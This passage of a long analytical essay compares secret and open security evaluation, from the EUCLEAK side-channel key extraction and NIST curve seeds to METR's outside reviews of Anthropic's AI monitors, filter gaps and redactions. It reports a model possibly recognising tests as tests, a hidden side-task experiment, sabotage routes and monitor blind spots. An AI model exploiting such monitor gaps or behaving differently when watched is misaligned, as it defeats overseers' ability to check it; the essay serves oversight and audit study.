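The purpose of a Common Criteria evaluation, part of an international scheme for certifying security products, is to have an independent party look for flaws. An accredited laboratory examines the product on behalf of a public certification body, and its search for vulnerabilities has five levels of rigour. At the upper levels, the manufacturer has to give the laboratory the implementation itself, while the public sees a certificate and a summary.

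*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described a flaw in the cryptographic library on secure chips from Infineon, a large German manufacturer. These chips store secret keys and are supposed to protect them even from someone holding the device. One is inside the YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to websites. Roche estimated that the flaw was more than 14 years old, and that the chips and the vulnerable code had gone through about 80 evaluations at the top two levels between 2010 and 2024.

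The chip signs messages with a method called ECDSA. For each signature it picks a secret random number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

where d is the owner's private key, h comes from the message, and r and s make up the signature. An observer may know everything in this equation except k and d. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can therefore rearrange it and get the private key:

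d = (sk − h)r⁻¹ mod n

The time Infineon's code took to compute k⁻¹ varied slightly with the numbers involved, and the variation showed up in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Roche needed a few minutes with the device to record the emissions and about 24 hours of computing to extract the key. He thought more engineering could cut the computing time to under an hour. A thief could then return the YubiKey and keep a working clone.

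Roche had less information than the laboratories. He found a programmable smart card with a similar chip, worked out Infineon's method from the card's emissions, and then tried the attack on a YubiKey. But he could spend a long time on one narrow question, while a laboratory must evaluate a whole product. He also believed nobody had shown this kind of attack on this version of the inversion algorithm before, so the laboratories may have tested conscientiously for every attack they knew about. The attack requires physical possession of the key, expensive equipment and skill, and Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because they still protect against phishing.

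A reader commenting on Schneier's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) thought the discovery undermined trust in the certification process as well as in Infineon. The 80 evaluations that missed the flaw were hardly independent, since they covered successive chips with the same library, and the laboratories share methods and may well reuse earlier results. The code was probably examined afresh far fewer than 80 times. If the evaluations had been independent, each with even a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, all 80 would have missed it less than 2 per cent of the time (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.016). Since they overlapped, they amount to one failure repeated many times, and are weak evidence of how often Common Criteria evaluations fail in general.

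Roche also listed earlier attacks that independent researchers had found on thoroughly evaluated chips, including his own firm's 2021 attack on the chip in Google's Titan login key. Yubico released a firmware update on 6 May 2024, four months before Roche published. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security met the criteria only with updated software and had to be recertified. Because Roche published his method, other people could test it themselves, which customers cannot do with a confidential laboratory report. Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) described how the security company NCC Group set about reproducing the method.

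### The unexplained curve seeds

Secrecy can also do damage when nobody has planted a weakness. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical structures that computers use to sign messages and agree on keys. The curves come with "seeds", arbitrary numbers that a scrambling function turns into one of each curve's coefficients. The scrambling stops anyone from choosing the coefficient directly, but somebody who secretly knew how to break certain curves could try seeds until one produced such a curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) assesses how much computation this kind of sabotage would take.

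The NSA supplied the seeds for the NIST curves without explanation, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. No outside reviewer vouched for how it had chosen them. Suspicion was reasonable because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026). The best available explanation came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who remembered scrambling a joke sentence, something like a request that he and a colleague get a raise. Neither of them could remember the details, and they found no archives to help.

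In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had solved the puzzle. Someone had generated the seeds with an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure to verify the claim. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd the program tried.

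This leaves too little choice for the sabotage people had feared. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness, but it would require choosing from about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, close to 2²⁶. About half the seeds that pass the known tests never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why, so Valsorda made the generous assumption that the NSA could choose among 16 candidates for each second. That makes about 2³⁰ possibilities, a trillion times fewer than the method would need.

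Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway, because many years of public attacks had found nothing. Valsorda thinks the doubts still did harm by weakening confidence in sound systems. The NSA could have avoided most of this in 2000 by publishing the program and its starting times, which would not have helped an attacker. By the time people were asking, the agency's staff could no longer reconstruct the answer. Anyone who keeps a design decision secret should at least record it well enough to prove later that it was made in good faith.

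In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had independently found weaknesses in the mathematics behind widely used cryptography. They reported the weaknesses to the US government but withheld the details from the public (Ferris, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto*), so the public has the companies' conclusion without the evidence for it. Both companies said there was no immediate threat (Chowdhary, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic*). The *New York Times* has since reported that the weakness lies in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography. The Ethereum Foundation has called one curve, BN254, insecure, but nobody has said which curves the companies' finding affects (Stone, 2026, *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*).

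### Evaluations nobody hears about

These cases are famous because something went wrong or looked as if it had. A confidential evaluation that finds every serious flaw before release usually results in a certificate and no news coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 closed evaluations miss a serious flaw. Outsiders eventually expose 5 of those 10, and they also examine and confirm 2 of the other 90. The public record then contains 5 failures out of 7 evaluations, or 71 per cent, when the true failure rate is 10 per cent.

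The record can also make secret evaluation look more successful than it was, because secrecy makes flaws harder for outsiders to find. Some evaluations that look successful are failures nobody has noticed yet. TEA1, for example, would have counted as a success for about 25 years.

The NSA published Skipjack because it had abandoned Clipper, not because someone had already broken the cipher, so Skipjack gives somewhat better evidence than the others. But it is only one example. As late as 2011, Blaze believed it was the only cipher of its type that the NSA had ever released, so outsiders could not say how the rest would have fared. A fairer sample would need evaluators who publish on a schedule, whether their findings are good or bad, as the board overseeing Britain's Huawei evaluation centre did.

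Open review also has failures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using an Anthropic model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, while it was a candidate in a public NIST competition. Unlike the systems evaluated in secret, HAWK had a public design that everyone could see while deciding whether to trust it. These cases show how closed evaluations fail, but they don't provide the failure rates needed to compare how much open and closed review catch.

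### From ciphers to AI control systems

A cipher is unusually easy to evaluate. Skipjack performs the same 32 steps every time, and anyone with the specification can build an identical copy and attack it on their own. This allows a precise claim, that no attack is faster than trying all 2⁸⁰ keys. Nobody can claim anything comparable for a trained filter or monitor. A monitor that catches 98 of 100 bad actions in a test may still be little use against an attacker who sticks to the kind it missed.

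Even with ciphers, though, the flaws were often outside the mathematics. Clipper's checksum was too short, and Infineon's code leaked information through its timing. AI control systems contain plenty of ordinary software that can fail in the same way. A reviewer asked to judge only the permission check in OpenAI's Control Room could correctly report that it works, even if a forgotten route to the model bypassed it. The five Skipjack reviewers were in a similar position. A published verdict on an AI control should therefore state which parts of the system the evaluators examined and which parts they saw but did not judge.

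The larger difference is that outsiders could test the earlier systems themselves after the verdict. Blaze had a card from the NSA, and Roche worked on devices that anyone can buy, but outsiders have no such access to a monitor that a company runs on its unreleased models. TEA1 also stayed in service long enough for outsiders to analyze it, whereas a company may replace a monitor within months. A mistaken verdict on the old monitor would then go undiscovered unless an incident had already exposed it. If few such mistakes come to light in the next several years, that will be only weak evidence that the evaluators' verdicts are correct.

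## How outside evaluators are let in

Outsiders cannot test a company's internal monitor themselves, so nearly everything the public learns about it comes from the company or the few evaluators it admits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that these evaluators usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

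METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI are on track to lose control of it, has conducted some of the best-documented outside evaluations. They are examples of structured diligence, in which evaluators work through agreed stages and see confidential material under set conditions. The stages run from agreeing on a question to checking what the company has changed, and the company has more power than the evaluators in most of them.

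### Scope, terms and choice of evaluator

The company often decides what will be evaluated before the evaluator arrives. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed a report in which Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic's report covered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. It left out other harms, including helping novices make biological weapons. A narrow scope keeps the work manageable, but evaluators can miss a serious flaw that falls outside it, as happened with the Clipper chip. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and to adjust the scope in response to what they find.

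The company largely dictates the confidentiality terms because it has the most to lose from a leak. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic admits only a small team under an enforceable contract. It keeps the rest of METR away from the team's work, including METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR's own policy, which METR (2026) described in February, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. These barriers make leaks less likely, but they may also exclude the colleague best able to spot a mistake.

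The company also chooses the evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asked for evaluators who know how evaluations go wrong and are independent, meaning they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A company that decides who qualifies can pick an evaluator likely to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would counter this with standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

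### Access and interviews

In 2025 METR worked mainly from documents. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of the risk report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on how autonomous Opus 4 was. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its verdict to depend on and asked the company to confirm them. It then pressed for more detail on points such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied in writing and in calls with staff.

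METR saw most of this material because Anthropic selected it or because METR thought to ask for it. A company could lie, but an honest answer to a question that slightly misses the point is probably a more common problem. Asking follow-up questions helps. 春夏冬 reported that when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report, it received the unedited text and 110 pages of extra material, then asked the company more than 70 further questions over two months.

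METR had greater access to Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Even Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so missing access does not fully explain the wide range.

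Under an arrangement announced on 15 October 2026, Anthropic gives six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly on a par with what its own risk team has. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The METR employees cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and they normally cannot see the models' architecture. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, a leak of this information would be particularly dangerous, and it seldom bears on risk. When it does, staff can share it with explicit internal approval.

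Evaluators who can search a company's systems depend much less on what the company chooses to show them. But a team of six can read only a tiny part of what thousands of employees produce, so they need to know where to look. Interviews are probably the best guide, especially without a manager in the room, because the people who run a control usually know its weak points. Anonymity is hard to promise, though, because if only three engineers knew about a fault, their manager can make a good guess at who mentioned it.

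### From draft to follow-up

Anthropic's 2025 report and METR's review of it went through several drafts in parallel. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. This presumably improved the report, but it also means readers saw an argument that the evaluator had helped to fix. They know how much fixing it needed only because METR gave both counts.

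The company reads the evaluator's draft before publication because evaluators make factual errors and may not realise that a harmless-looking detail would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct facts without any influence over conclusions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent each of the four participating companies a courtesy draft as a notice one week before the planned publication date, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

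The company has much more influence if it holds a publication veto, the right to stop an evaluator from publishing. Anthropic had a veto over a review of misalignment risk that METR published on 20 October 2026, and also had the right to delete any part of it. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic deleted nothing, and discussions before publication changed some wording and improved one experiment's method but did not change any conclusions. The review was fairly harsh, so the veto did not keep METR from being critical in this case. Outsiders cannot tell how often vetoes matter, because they would not know that a blocked review existed.

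The terms announced in October 2026 give Anthropic no veto, but Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain categories fixed in advance, and it makes the final decision on what belongs in them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was deleted. In *Our approach to working with AI companies*, published on 14 October 2026, METR also reserves the right to disclose whether a company made deletions and whether any finding depended significantly on the deleted material.

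METR's study of research speed came out three weeks after the announcement, but Anthropic could still delete any non-public information from it, and deleted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This broader right may have applied because the work had begun in August. Future reports will show whether the narrower categories make a practical difference.

A company can also keep bad news out of a joint report by leaving. In the four-company exercise, any participant could withdraw silently until it had approved the release of its information. Suppose ten companies take part, three have a serious problem, and two of those three withdraw. The public then reads about one serious problem among eight companies, when the true figure is three among ten. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but because companies could leave silently, readers can't tell from the report whether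 any others had started.

A company can change its controls the day after the evaluators leave, so follow-up depends mostly on goodwill. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of one part of Anthropic's February risk report, explained the differences, and promised to publish another if Anthropic's final wording affected METR's opinion. METR also tentatively plans to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. In other exercises that tested companies' internal monitoring, evaluators found faults and reported them privately.

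### What three sets of terms allowed

METR's terms have improved in about a year, though not evenly.

| | 2025 pilot review | February to March 2026 exercise | Employee-like access, announced October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One risk report at one company | Four companies in one month | Six METR employees at one company, with no end date announced |
| What METR could see | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample test data | Each company's most capable internal models with their raw reasoning, and information on how it used and monitored AI | Most internal tools and systems, but no customer data or privileged material, and normally no model architecture |
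| Payment | No money; METR accepts free model use | No money; METR accepts free model use | No money; talks about METR funding part of the work itself |
| Contact with staff | Written answers and calls with key employees | Company staff worked with METR on the process | Staff may talk to METR as they would to colleagues |
| Publication | METR commented publicly on Anthropic's deletions | No company approval of the report, but deletions and silent exit allowed | No veto; deletions in set categories, which METR may criticise |

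The October arrangement is the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic has defined. In the lowest, the company decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow investigation and must approve publication. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to deletions in set categories. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. 春夏冬 noted that the industry has no common standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, so another company could use the same terms for much less access.

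### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a common scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Three of the paper's contributors worked at METR, so the scale isn't an entirely independent measure of METR's work. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the company as a whole. At AAL-3 auditors would make still fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

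The levels match fairly well the questions an evaluator may have about a control. An AAL-1 audit can establish that a filter exists and works on the system the auditors tested, under the conditions they chose. It reveals little about coverage, because a filter may work on one product and be missing from another. Auditors need the company-wide view of AAL-2 to assess coverage.

It is harder for evaluators to confirm that the filter they inspected is the one in use. At AAL-2, auditors can compare the filter with records they obtain themselves, but a company determined to deceive them could falsify those records too, and only AAL-4 would rule that out. Brundage and colleagues also warn that even a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest, and they want a finding to lapse when one of its main assumptions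 no longer holds.

METR's 2025 review fits the description of AAL-1. The employee-like access looks closer to AAL-2, but only if METR uses it to examine the company broadly.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic disclosed in its risk report of 14 August 2026 that its biological-weapons filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

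The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached the people whose job was to review them. Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the dangerous conversations, since people read fewer than a hundred.

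Neither a test of Anthropic's public chatbot nor a test of the filter could have found the gap. METR's 2025 review and its four-company exercise both took place during those eleven months, but one concerned sabotage and the other concerned AI agents operating without permission, so neither gave METR a reason to look for it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did cover biological weapons, but Anthropic had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk, so a reviewer working from the report would have had to think of that route independently. SecureBio published its review of the biological section in July, after Anthropic had closed the gap, so that review is not a clear test of whether a document review could have found the gap.

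An audit at AAL-2 could have found the gap by comparing the number of answers the company's servers produced with the number the filter checked, and asking about any difference. Reading the filter's logs would not have been enough, because the conversations it missed were not recorded there. Spot checks would be less reliable than the comparison. If a company had twenty routes to its models and one lacked the filter, testing five routes at random would find the gap only a quarter of the time. Testing all twenty would be certain to find it if the list of routes was complete.

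Employee-like access would have let METR make this comparison, but it would not have guaranteed that anyone did. Anthropic's own employees had full access for eleven months while the filters were off. An outside team might help if its task were to look for gaps between different teams' responsibilities. That task would need to be in writing, because the exclusion of customer data could otherwise lead to arguments about which traffic the team may count.

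Anthropic reported the gap itself, and The Next Web found no comparable disclosures from its rivals about their safeguards. The company also corrected its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic deserves credit for this candour, but the episode is also a reason not to rely on candour alone, because for eleven months the company had nothing to report. The Next Web noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so.

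### Whether METR is a real check

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier AI company let in evaluators such as METR, citing as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replied that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and too easy to remove.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient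 Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits having no proof.

METR is funded by donations and, according to its website, cannot accept any from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around 71 million dollars over six months, according to METR's *Updates*, so no AI company can threaten its payroll. But a company that stopped supplying tokens could make METR's research much more difficult. METR normally uses so many that when a thief used one of its keys for three weeks in 2026, stealing credits worth about 600,000 dollars, it did not notice at first.

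METR's publications are a better test of its independence than its disclosure of social ties, which does not remove them. Two of its reviews contain findings that a captured evaluator would be unlikely to volunteer. In its review of 20 October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a higher risk. Two weeks later, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by July.

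METR has also admitted that relationships affect its work. In the four-company exercise, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and set a fairly high bar for contesting deletions. A reader replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. On this evidence, Gyges goes too far in treating METR's independence as worthless, but is right that keeping companies' goodwill limits what METR reports.

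Whether six people are too few depends on the task. They could compare traffic counts or trace how an alarm reaches an engineer, but they could not watch the whole company. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators with the same access.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready, a problem that more staff would not solve. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. This seriously limits verdicts about a model's intentions, but it matters less for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a filter runs on all traffic.

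### The comparison with bank supervisors

Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can send METR away, and the October terms do not resolve it. Bank supervisors have powers that no contract with an AI company has given METR. They can demand a bank's records and order it to change its conduct, and the bank cannot cancel its supervision because it dislikes a finding. Obstructing a bank examination is a crime in the United States, though Gyges is imprecise in writing that regulators send bankers to prison, since that takes a prosecutor and a court.

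METR has one advantage over a bank examiner, whose ratings of individual banks normally stay confidential. It can publish its findings, and it may also state what access it received. If Anthropic shut it out or quietly narrowed its access, METR could say so publicly. The threat of bad publicity probably restrains a company that has built its reputation on safety, but it would do so much less if competitors admitted no evaluators, or if the finding at stake would damage the company more than the publicity.

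Bank supervision also shows that an examiner can take money from the firms it examines if they cannot refuse to pay. American national banks fund their main federal supervisor through compulsory fees. AI evaluation has no such system. Anthropic would like a pooled fund or government to pay for evaluation eventually, but for now it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for this work, 春夏冬 reported. This is in tension with Anthropic's own requirement of financial independence, though one client's fees may matter little to a firm of Accenture's size.

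### The evaluator as a target

An evaluator that works with several companies holds secrets from all of them, and may have weaker security than any of them. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. METR (2026) distinguished published data, access to public models, sensitive access to private models, and highly sensitive business information such as training methods or internal incidents. It found no evidence that attackers had obtained anything in the last two categories, but they came close in one of the incidents.

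In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a flaw in the application silently switched off its login check, leaving it open to the internet for several days. A thief used the opening to steal an API key and spend $600,000 in AI credits. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, and the key gave access only to public models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* treated the sum as the credits' commercial value rather than METR's loss, because the credits had been free.

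In May, attackers persistently probed METR's public systems, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. At the time, a METR service was accidentally exposing a database of unpublished evaluation results, which was supposed to contain nothing sensitive but included some output from private models. METR took the service down when it learned of the attacks, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the flaw. The attackers had briefly probed the same service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

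METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and increased its monitoring. Before these incidents, it required hardware-based logins and approved devices for most services, and let researchers open transcripts only from models they were authorised to see, as METR (2026) described in February. The March breach happened on a personal server outside those protections, and in May the sensitive data was in a database where it should not have been. Such protections help only if people keep sensitive data in the systems they cover. Two near-misses at one organisation are too few to estimate how often leaks happen, but a company would be unwise to assume they never do.

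Giving METR's team Anthropic laptops and desks should reduce the risk of leaks, because most of the confidential material can stay on Anthropic's systems. But Anthropic then controls the machines its evaluators work on, so if they begin to suspect that the company is hiding something, they will need to keep their notes elsewhere.

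## What redaction removes and what readers can still infer

Evaluators who work inside a company see far more than the public does. The company removes passages from its risk report before releasing it and may remove more from the evaluator's review of that report, so important evidence can be missing from either document. Readers who have only the edited versions cannot tell whether a missing passage matters, but the evaluator has usually read the full text and can at least tell them whether it does.

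### Four criteria for judging redactions

A redaction is a passage removed from the public version of a document. METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria in its 2025 pilot review, and used the same criteria in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic's report concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which had been publicly available for some weeks.

| Criterion | What METR asks | What it found in March 2026 |
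|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much did the company remove, and what kind of material? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Does METR agree with the reasons the company gave publicly? | Mostly; Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four and public safety for one |
| Balance | Do the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency? | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
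| Materiality | Does a missing passage bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions |

METR had minor objections to two of the labels. It said that one of the four passages marked as intellectual property contained none, although it agreed that the passage was commercially sensitive. It would also have labelled the fifth passage "public safety and operational security" rather than public safety alone. The difference matters because readers have only the label to tell them what was removed. "Public safety" suggests dangerous knowledge, such as details of a weapon, while "operational security" suggests details of how the company protects itself, which in a report on sabotage probably means a control.

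Readers usually care most about materiality, meaning whether the missing passage would change their own conclusion. METR's test is narrower because it covers only passages that bear on a disagreement between METR and the company. If METR accepted a claim because of a redacted test result, the result would not be material under this test, even though a reader who couldn't see it might reasonably doubt the claim. METR partly made up for this by stating how much the redacted passages influenced its conclusions overall and marking where they informed its opinions.

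The five redactions mattered little because METR's main objections concerned public information. METR thought the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But Anthropic's public system card shows that three of the 16 had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. A careful reader could have found this by comparing two public documents.

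METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. It added that its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that was also public.

### Omissions that leave no mark

A footnote can mark a passage that Anthropic removed from the Opus 4.6 report, but not information that Anthropic never included. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the report, and some of the private answers changed METR's assessment. METR did not review whether each of those answers should have been public.

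One answer concerned a scan of Anthropic's training environments for any that reward a model for seeking power. The scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the environments, but Anthropic staff had made a basic check of those and found nothing more worrying there. This and other details led METR to downgrade a significant issue to a minor one. Another answer concerned a test of whether the model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than the published result. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors nobody had caught. Readers know about both answers only because METR described them in its review.

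Rewording can also remove information. Before publication, METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training. Readers can still learn what matters for safety, because the published version explains that the differences were plausibly large enough that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one.

A company can also put the evidence in a separate document. For a review of a different Anthropic risk report in May 2026, METR received a private supplement that contained an internal review, some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and details of a staff survey. The supplement was never part of the report, so the report had no visible gap where the evidence was missing. METR nevertheless published its conclusions that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion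 and that the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed it.

### Withheld examples that changed the assessment

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, because METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic offered it broader access. That version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

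The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers internal monitoring in detail, in an appendix with sections on how the company evaluates its monitors and on their important limitations. A reader could study the whole appendix and still form too favourable a view of the monitoring.

Anthropic kept the examples out of its own public report, but it didn't use its veto or delete METR's statement that they mattered. Readers can infer from that statement which way to adjust their opinion of the monitoring, but not how far, because they can't know whether the monitors missed one unusual kind of action or many ordinary ones.

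This problem is likely to recur with control systems. If the withheld examples described actions that a monitor had missed, they would have been useful to an attacker for the same reason they were useful to METR. The passages a company has the best reason to withhold may therefore be the ones that would most change a reader's conclusion. Passages that describe a control working are much safer to publish.

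Redaction can make the public record misleading even if nobody intends it. Suppose a monitor caught 14 of 20 bad actions. The company publishes ten of the successes but only one of the failures, because the others would reveal blind spots. Readers see a monitor that caught 10 of 11 bad actions, or 91 per cent, when the true rate is 70 per cent. The company could correct this by publishing the overall totals and a rough account of how serious the failures were. It could release the remaining examples once it had fixed the blind spots.

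### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 concerned the pace of research at Anthropic, not a control system, but it shows how much evidence a company can remove from an evaluator's report while leaving the main conclusion in place. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reported that METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

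Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could accelerate other AI developers. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly has a reason to accept this argument, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would also make it.

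The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and was 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR also used the private evidence to reach its overall estimate of about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three. Most but not all of its team agreed with that estimate.

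METR's overall estimate is close to the one from the public index, so the redacted evidence probably did not strongly support a very different figure. It also doesn't seem to have narrowed the uncertainty much, since METR's range is no tighter than the index's confidence interval. This inference is rough because the two ranges measure different things, but it fits METR's remark that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

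Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the redactions as a hint that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. METR's remark only partly supports this reading. Mowshowitz also listed among the report's central conclusions that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have little evidence for this conclusion beyond METR's own statement. The same is largely true of METR's guess that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which METR called substantially uncertain.

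### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

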